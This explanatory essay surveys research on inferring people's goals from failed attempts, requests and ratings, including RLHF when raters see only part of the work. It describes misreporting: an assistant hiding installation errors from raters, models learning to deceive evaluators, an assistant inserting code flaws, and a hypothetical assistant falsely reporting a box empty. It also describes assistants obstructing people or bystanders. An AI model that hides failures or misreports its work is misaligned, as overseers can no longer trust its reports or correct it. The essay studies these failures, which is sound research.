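| Approximately Boltzmann-rational model | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Model that imitates people | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |

The Boltzmann-rational model built about three times as much as people did in the first three minutes, and it predicted their individual actions very poorly. Pure imitation predicted actions best but was too slow, probably because its small mistakes accumulated. The combined model came closest to people's pace and produced the best assistants overall.

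With this model as the simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house, and the person's building actions fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy the expert helper built only 3%. Real people then built the same house alone and with different helpers. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for a human expert, and needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than without help. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

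This is good evidence that a realistic model of people makes a better assistant, but we can learn much less from it about people who give up. The participants were shown the plan as a transparent overlay on the game and could place any block in it, so the assistant saved them work they could have done alone. Nothing in the game could lead the assistant to mistake a limit on what participants could do for a preference, or the reverse.

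Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a variant that rewards the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can do the building itself.

### Robots that bring about a revealing choice

A machine can also arrange matters so that whatever the person does next will be informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call a situation a *critical decision point* if people with different goals would do different things there. They score a situation s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals,

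M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), where the sum runs over every pair of goals i and j

Here πᵢ gives the probability of each next action for someone with goal i, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are.

By this measure, the offer of help makes the puzzle box a critical decision point. With two goals and two actions, D can be the difference between the two women's probabilities of quitting, or of declining when help is offered. Without the offer, the women quit 62% and 73% of the time, so D is 0.11. With the offer, D is 0.73.

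Ghose and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen, where a robot and a person take turns working on one of 30 meals and only the person knows which. At each turn, the robot plans four steps ahead. It favors actions that are useful for many recipes and that make the person's next move likely to narrow down the recipe. For example, if the robot fetches the ingredients that a salad and a stew share, the person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which distinguishes the two meals.

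A meal took an average of 18.7 steps with no wasted steps. With the new method, the robot and its simulated partner took 0.70 extra steps, compared with 9.46 for a version that ignored the history of actions and 7.02 and 11.0 for two existing methods. In two case studies with a real robot, one of the researchers played the person. The new method led to one extra step in one case and three in the other, while the alternatives led to between seven and ten.

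The simulated cooks followed correct recipes from start to finish. The robot assumes that the person has one fixed goal from a known list and can carry out every step. If that assumption is false, the method could make things worse for the very people who need help, because the robot leaves them to do the step that would reveal their goal. A cook with arthritis who can't open the jar of nuts will do something else, and the robot will treat this as evidence that she wants a meal without nuts.

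The same assumption would hide the value of an offer of help at the puzzle box. A machine whose model assumes the woman can open the box alone calculates a difference of 0.73 between the two goals before anyone offers help. By that calculation, watching her struggle unaided is already as informative as the offer would be.

### Helping without inferring the goal

A helper might avoid all this by giving people more control over what happens and letting them use it as they like. *Empowerment* measures that control as the largest possible *mutual information* between a person's actions and the state that follows, meaning the most bits someone could learn about the outcome from knowing what the person did.

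For the puzzle box, the outcome is whether the lid is open or closed. If a try succeeds 5% of the time, the woman's empowerment is only 0.027 bits, because the lid nearly always stays closed whatever she does. If she can have the box opened by saying yes, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the helper opens the box without asking, and the lid can't be closed again, her empowerment is zero, because nothing she does affects the outcome. Her empowerment is therefore higher with an offer than with either silence or unrequested help, and this comparison doesn't require an estimate of what the contents are worth to her.

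Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add this quantity to the assistant's reward:

reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts. They propose it for people who may not be fully rational and may not reach their goal on their own. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also want to avoid the damage a slightly wrong reward function can do. They object that earlier methods measured empowerment over a single time step, and they offer a method that covers many steps. This would matter for the box, because a hint about the eleventh of fourteen moves gives her no more control over what happens in the next second.

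Even when measured over more steps, empowerment doesn't account for whether a person can work out what to do. It is defined as the largest mutual information that any choice of actions could produce. A woman who can't work out the fourteen moves can still physically make them, so her empowerment is already a full bit, and a helper that maximises it has no reason to give her a hint. The discouraged woman who could open the box but thinks she can't also has a full bit of empowerment.

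Many researchers instead use *effective empowerment*, which depends on the actions the person tends to take. This measure reflects the fact that she never finds the sequence. But taken literally, it is also low for people who know what they want. A woman who wants the contents and accepts the offer 99.99% of the time has an effective empowerment of about 0.002 bits, less than when she was struggling alone, because her action is so predictable that it carries almost no information.

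Giving one person more control can also leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids containing a user, an assistant and a bystander whom the assistant isn't meant to help. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and act on it. The table shows how often, in 100 random layouts per row, each assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would.

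| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of this was obstruction. In one layout, the empowerment assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user.

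The assistant that inferred goals harmed the bystander more often in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in the last two, so these harms are not a reason to go back to inferring goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal.

They also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, this left the bystander better off in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The users and bystanders in these experiments were simple path-planning programs that didn't adapt to the assistant, so we can't infer from these percentages how often real assistants would cause such harm.

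### Other reasons to say yes or no

The figures of 76% and 0.01% hold only if the woman accepts or declines solely because of what she thinks of the contents. People have other reasons, and the model needs a separate addition for each.

**Politeness.** She may accept because refusing feels rude. Suppose saying no subtracts 2 from her reward, whether or not she wants the contents. A woman who doesn't want them then accepts 73% of the time instead of 27%, and a yes raises the probability that she wants them only from 46% to 54%. A no is still decisive, because she refused even though it felt rude.

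The model can represent this as a separate penalty for refusing. The helper can estimate the penalty from her responses to offers known to be useless to her. If she accepts 73% of these offers at a price of 1, the penalty must be about 2. The helper could also avoid the problem by leaving an opened box within reach and going away, so that she can ignore it without refusing anyone.

**Wanting to do it herself.** A refusal can come from someone who badly wants the box open but would get no satisfaction from having it opened for her. Suppose this is true of one in ten of the women who want the contents, and that help would lower each one's satisfaction by 10 points. They would then decline as often as someone who doesn't care. After a refusal, the probability that the woman wants the contents would be 8%, instead of the 0.01% in the original calculation, which left such people out. If it were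 true of only one in a hundred, the probability would be 0.9%.

The reward function in an assistance game can express a person's preference for doing something herself, because it depends on the machine's actions as well as on the state. It can give a higher reward when she opens a lid than when the machine opens it. Designers often leave this preference out. In the building game, a correct block earned the same reward whoever placed it, so an assistant could not learn that someone wanted to build their own front door.

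After a refusal, the helper would learn almost nothing from repeating the same offer, because a woman who wants to open the box herself is exactly as likely to accept as one who doesn't want the contents. Offering a single move might distinguish the two, since a woman who wants to solve the puzzle may welcome it as a hint, while one with no interest in the box has little use for either kind of help.

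**Wanting it because of the offer.** An offer can make a person want something they hadn't cared about, by drawing attention to it or making it seem more desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude this possibility by treating θ as fixed, and Ghose and colleagues do so by assuming that people don't switch goals during a task. Suppose the offer has a 20% chance of making a woman want the contents if she didn't already. If she accepts, there is an 83% chance that she wants them now, but only a 67% chance that she wanted them before the offer.

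To represent this, the model needs two variables, her goal before the offer and her goal after it, and a rule for how the machine's actions affect the change. Making offers to randomly chosen people and comparing their later behaviour with that of people who got no offer could help estimate that rule. The designer must then decide which goal the machine should serve. A machine rewarded for satisfying whatever she wants at the end could earn more reward by making her want things that are easy to supply. One that serves only her earlier goal would not help with a wish she now sincerely has.

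An offer could also revive an old wish. If the woman had stopped wanting the contents because she decided she could never have them, her acceptance would look the same as that of someone who had never thought about them until the helper spoke. Her behavior before the offer may distinguish the two cases. With the earlier numbers, five failed tries before she quit already gave an 82% probability that she wanted the contents.

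## Requests and ratings from people who cannot do the task

Someone who wants a puzzle box opened can say so. Most people who use an AI assistant today type an instruction, so the assistant doesn't have to watch them try and fail first. Inferring goals from failed attempts may therefore seem rarely necessary.

This objection has considerable merit, because a request can name a result that the speaker does not know how to produce. The woman with arthritis and the woman who is lost after the sixth move can both say "please open this", regardless of how well they handle the panels.

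A request can also be stronger evidence than accepting an offer. Suppose the woman could ask for any of a hundred things, wants at most one of them, and loses 1 by asking. After she has quit once, the probability that she wants the contents is 46%. With β = 1, she asks for the box to be opened 99.5% of the time if she wants the contents, and about 1% of the time if she wants nothing. Asking raises the probability to 99%, while accepting an offer raised it only to 76%. Someone who doesn't want the contents might well accept an offer, but would rarely make this particular request.

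People choose their requests, like their other actions, based on what they expect to result. An assistant that takes requests at face value can therefore misjudge the person's goals, much as an observer can when watching someone quit.

### Three requests that mislead

**Asking for what seems possible.** The woman thinks nobody can open the box, so she asks where on her shelves it would look best. Suppose the contents are worth 10 to her, a good place on the shelf is worth 2, and making any request subtracts 1. She thinks the assistant has a 5% chance of opening the box. Asking it to try is then worth −0.5, asking about the shelf is worth 1, and saying nothing is worth 0.

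She asks about the shelf 63% of the time if she wants the contents and 67% of the time if she doesn't. If the odds were even before she asked, the probability that she wants them is 49% afterward. An assistant that assumes she knows it can open the box would put the probability at 0.05%, because it would expect her to ask for the box to be opened if she wanted the contents. It would therefore give her good advice about the shelf but never mention opening the box.

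A person may ask for a step in a plan that won't work. For example, she may ask for a hairdryer to soften the glue she thinks is holding a box's lid down, when the lid is actually held by a catch. If the assistant treats the request as her whole goal, it brings the hairdryer, but she loses a point and the box stays closed.

The assistant can infer from her request that her goal involves the box only if it allows for her false belief. If it assumes she knows about the catch, it will look for another reason she might want a hairdryer, such as wet hair. Her hair may in fact be wet. The assistant can bring the hairdryer and also mention the catch, which takes one more sentence and could be worth 9 to her.

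People sometimes leave details out of a request because they don't seem to need saying. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month, using a credit card. Instead the chatbot pays at once with all the money in the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees the customer can't pay.

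Suppose the customer would lose 5 points from the fees and 0.1 points from the effort of mentioning the card. A customer who knew what the chatbot was about to do would fail to mention the card less than 1% of the time. A customer who thinks the chatbot will use the card anyway would fail to mention it 52% of the time, the same rate as a customer who doesn't mind how the rent gets paid. So the omission is no evidence that the customer doesn't mind. But a chatbot that assumes the customer knew its plan would lower the probability that they care from 50% to about 1%.

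All three requests fit a definition that Sikes and Sreedharan take from earlier work. A stated goal is *misaligned* if some sequence of actions would achieve everything the person asked for but not everything they want.

An assistant can often fix this by asking a question. If it asked the woman whether she wanted the box open, she would say yes. But an assistant that puts the probability that she wants this at 0.05% has little reason to ask.

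### Can language models find the missing goals?

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can recover goals that a person left out, and whether asking questions helps. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains, each with two to six true goals. They then made two altered copies of each problem, one for the robot and one for the person. The robot's copy lacked some of the goals. The person's copy contained two to four false facts about the starting situation, so the person expected a short plan to work when it wouldn't.

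In one example, the person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's grip, but the robot knows only about the first goal. A language model receives the robot's goals, both versions of the starting situation, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. Its answer counts as correct only if it names every true goal and nothing else. The plan helps because all the true goals would hold at the end of it if the person's beliefs were correct, but so would many facts the person doesn't care about.

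The researchers tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, but many of the Mistral and Llama runs didn't finish. In a second experiment, which left out Llama, each model first wrote questions for the person. A version of DeepSeek-R1 that knew the true goals answered in the person's place. The table shows how often the two models with the most complete results named exactly the right goals, with the final question worded the same way in both experiments.

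| Domain | Gemma, without questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, without questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making snacks for children | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring with rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Pointing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Averaged over the five domains, the answers raised Gemma's score from 18% to 24% and lowered Qwen's from 29% to 24%. Mistral's score on the blocks rose from 3% to 7%. One likely reason for the mixed result is that the models more often added goals the person didn't have. Gemma did this in 17% of its answers without questions and 33% with them, and Qwen's rate rose from 11% to 36%.

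None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told it to, though the prompts in the first experiment required an immediate answer.

These scores are low given how much help the models had. The models could compare the person's beliefs with the facts line by line, which an assistant can't do with a real user. The simulated person often just listed the goals when asked, which made the task easier than Sikes and Sreedharan intended. It also sometimes gave false information, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure how much good answers would help.

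The researchers tested fairly small models and left paid ones to future work, so the results don't show how the strongest current assistants would do. The test also covers only people who have a plan and think it will work. The woman who asks about shelves has no plan for opening the box, so she would give a model less information for inferring her goal. Sikes and Sreedharan cite other approaches, including training models to ask for clarification and a 2026 method that extracts a user's goals from open-ended conversation.

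### Rating work that one can only partly see

Developers also use people's opinions of finished work to learn what those people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons, then train the machine further to produce work that the function scores highly.

Ratings avoid one difficulty with failed attempts, because a person can often judge a result they couldn't produce. Someone who can't solve a Rubik's cube can still recognise a solved one, so a beginner's rating on that task is as good as an expert's. Ratings are less reliable when the person can't check the work either.

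RLHF usually assumes that raters choose between two pieces of work by the Boltzmann formula, comparing the total reward, G, from everything that happened in each. If raters see everything and follow this formula, enough comparisons determine G except for an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when raters see only part of it. Their rater forms a belief about what happened and judges a piece of work, A, by its average reward under that belief:

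G_obs(A) = Σ P(s | what the rater saw of A) × G(s), where the sum runs over everything, s, that might have happened

Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as judgements of what really happened, so it learns G_obs instead of G and trains the machine to do whatever looks best.

In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then has to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can skip CUDA, try to install it, or try while discarding any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have skipped the installation, or may have failed and hidden the failure.

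Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because nobody knows there is anything to repair. Suppose also that an attempt succeeds half the time. If a rater sees nothing about CUDA in a log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, the rater values that log at 0.2 × −5 = −1.

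| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to a rater with 20% suspicion | How it looks to a rater with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Tries, and shows any errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Training favours hiding errors until the rater's suspicion reaches 80%, because a silent log looks better to a trusting rater than an error message. Lang and colleagues ran their own version of the example with a simulated rater, and the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the predicted threshold.

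But more suspicion isn't always better. If an attempt succeeds only 30% of the time, skipping CUDA is the best choice, and an attempt that shows its errors is worth −1. The rater with 90% suspicion still values a silent log at −4.5. The assistant therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, so that the rater can see it isn't hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues call these two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than a reference policy, and raters overestimate it by more on average. In overjustification, raters underestimate a policy by less than they underestimate the reference policy, but its true value is lower. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan the next step.

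They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. The reason is a piece of bookkeeping:

average overestimate − average underestimate = how good the work looks − how good it is

The policy that RLHF chooses looks better to raters than the truly best policy but is worse, so the difference between its apparent and true quality (apparent minus true) is larger. Raters must therefore either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best policy.

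The result depends on raters not knowing how the machine behaves. If they knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. Real raters may learn some of the machine's tricks but are unlikely to learn all of them. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had limited time or couldn't see everything.

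### Modelling what the rater believed

If a designer knew what raters believed, an algorithm could attach each rating to the events the rater had in mind. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases, with a simulated rater whose beliefs the algorithm knew. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck.

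Knowing the rater's beliefs may not be enough, as the remaining failure shows. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. Suppose a rater who sees that log considers both cases equally likely and rates it 6. This rating fits a person who values both kinds of success at 6, but it fits equally well a person who values an ordinary success at 0 and a success with discarded errors at 12. More ratings of that log cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and an algorithm that infers the second set of values will teach the assistant to discard errors.

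*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's belief as a list of *features* and how strongly the rater thinks each one is present. This is more realistic than assuming that raters assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, which people don't do. The model assumes that a rating is the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature.

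In an early RLHF experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so they approved. An algorithm that took the raters' beliefs into account could treat their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, not hover in front of it.

This method can correct a mistaken rating. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates computer code that may contain a security flaw. Suppose working code is worth 4 to them and a flaw subtracts 5. They miss the flaw in one program and rate it 4 instead of -1. But if they never notice a flaw in anything they rate, the ratings fit any value for flaws, including a positive one, and an assistant could learn to add flaws.

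Suppose they rate one more working program, notice its flaw, and give it −1. An algorithm with information about which flaw they noticed can infer that flaws are worth −1 − 4 = −5, and that the first program also deserved −1. Raters don't have to catch every fault for this to work, but they must sometimes catch every kind that matters, unless its value can be inferred from other information about them.

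The algorithm also has to know what the rater noticed. This is a strong requirement, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute that doesn't need the rater's exact concepts. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other can produce. If a model covers the rater's real one and leaves no ambiguity of its own, fitting it to the ratings recovers what the rater values.

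A covering model can leave more ambiguity than the rater's real model, so it may need extra assumptions. In a small example, a robot hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the rater sees the grid only from below. The rater cares about the hand's position relative to the button, not about how the scene is rotated or mirrored. A model that lists all sixteen arrangements separately still covers the rater's model, and it leaves no ambiguity if rotated and mirrored arrangements must have equal value. Without that restriction, the inferred values could include a reward for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image. The ratings would not reveal this, because the two arrangements look the same from below and the reward and penalty cancel out.

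For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model out of a large language model:

1. The model reads a full record of the work, and its internal activations serve as the true features.
2. A second version of the model stands in for the rater. It might see only what the rater saw, respond to a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator, or be an earlier and less capable copy.
3. An algorithm fits a value to each of the second version's features so that they reproduce the ratings.
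4. It then applies those values to the first version's features to score the work as it really was.

Lang and Forré call the second step the most speculative. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the work internally, and then the stand-in would detect faults that the rater missed. The proposal also assumes that the first version understands the work well enough to represent every fault that matters. Lang and Forré support these ideas with theorems and leave the experiments to others, so the evidence that modelling a rater's beliefs improves training comes from the four small cases with a simulated rater.

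### How quitting and rating mislead

Quitting can hide a goal that the person couldn't reach. Ratings can also misstate the quality of a result if the person giving them couldn't check it. In both cases, the observer's mistake is to use the facts in the formula instead of the person's beliefs.

Someone who gives up tends to make a thing they want look worthless, while a trusting rater tends to make poor work look good. Training can also make the rater's errors worse. The woman's difficulty with the panels stays the same whatever a machine infers from it, but RLHF selects for outputs that a rater will overestimate, so a blind spot that rarely mattered before training can become the one the machine exploits most.

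The remedies also differ. Offering help can reveal what a person who quit wanted, but a rater needs more information about the work, such as a test result showing whether CUDA runs.

Both errors may occur at once with the people who need an assistant most. Suppose the woman asks the assistant to open the box, and the assistant fails but tells her the box is empty. She can't look inside, so she may well believe the report and rate it highly. She will then stop asking about the box, and an observer who doesn't know what the assistant told her may conclude that she never cared much about it.
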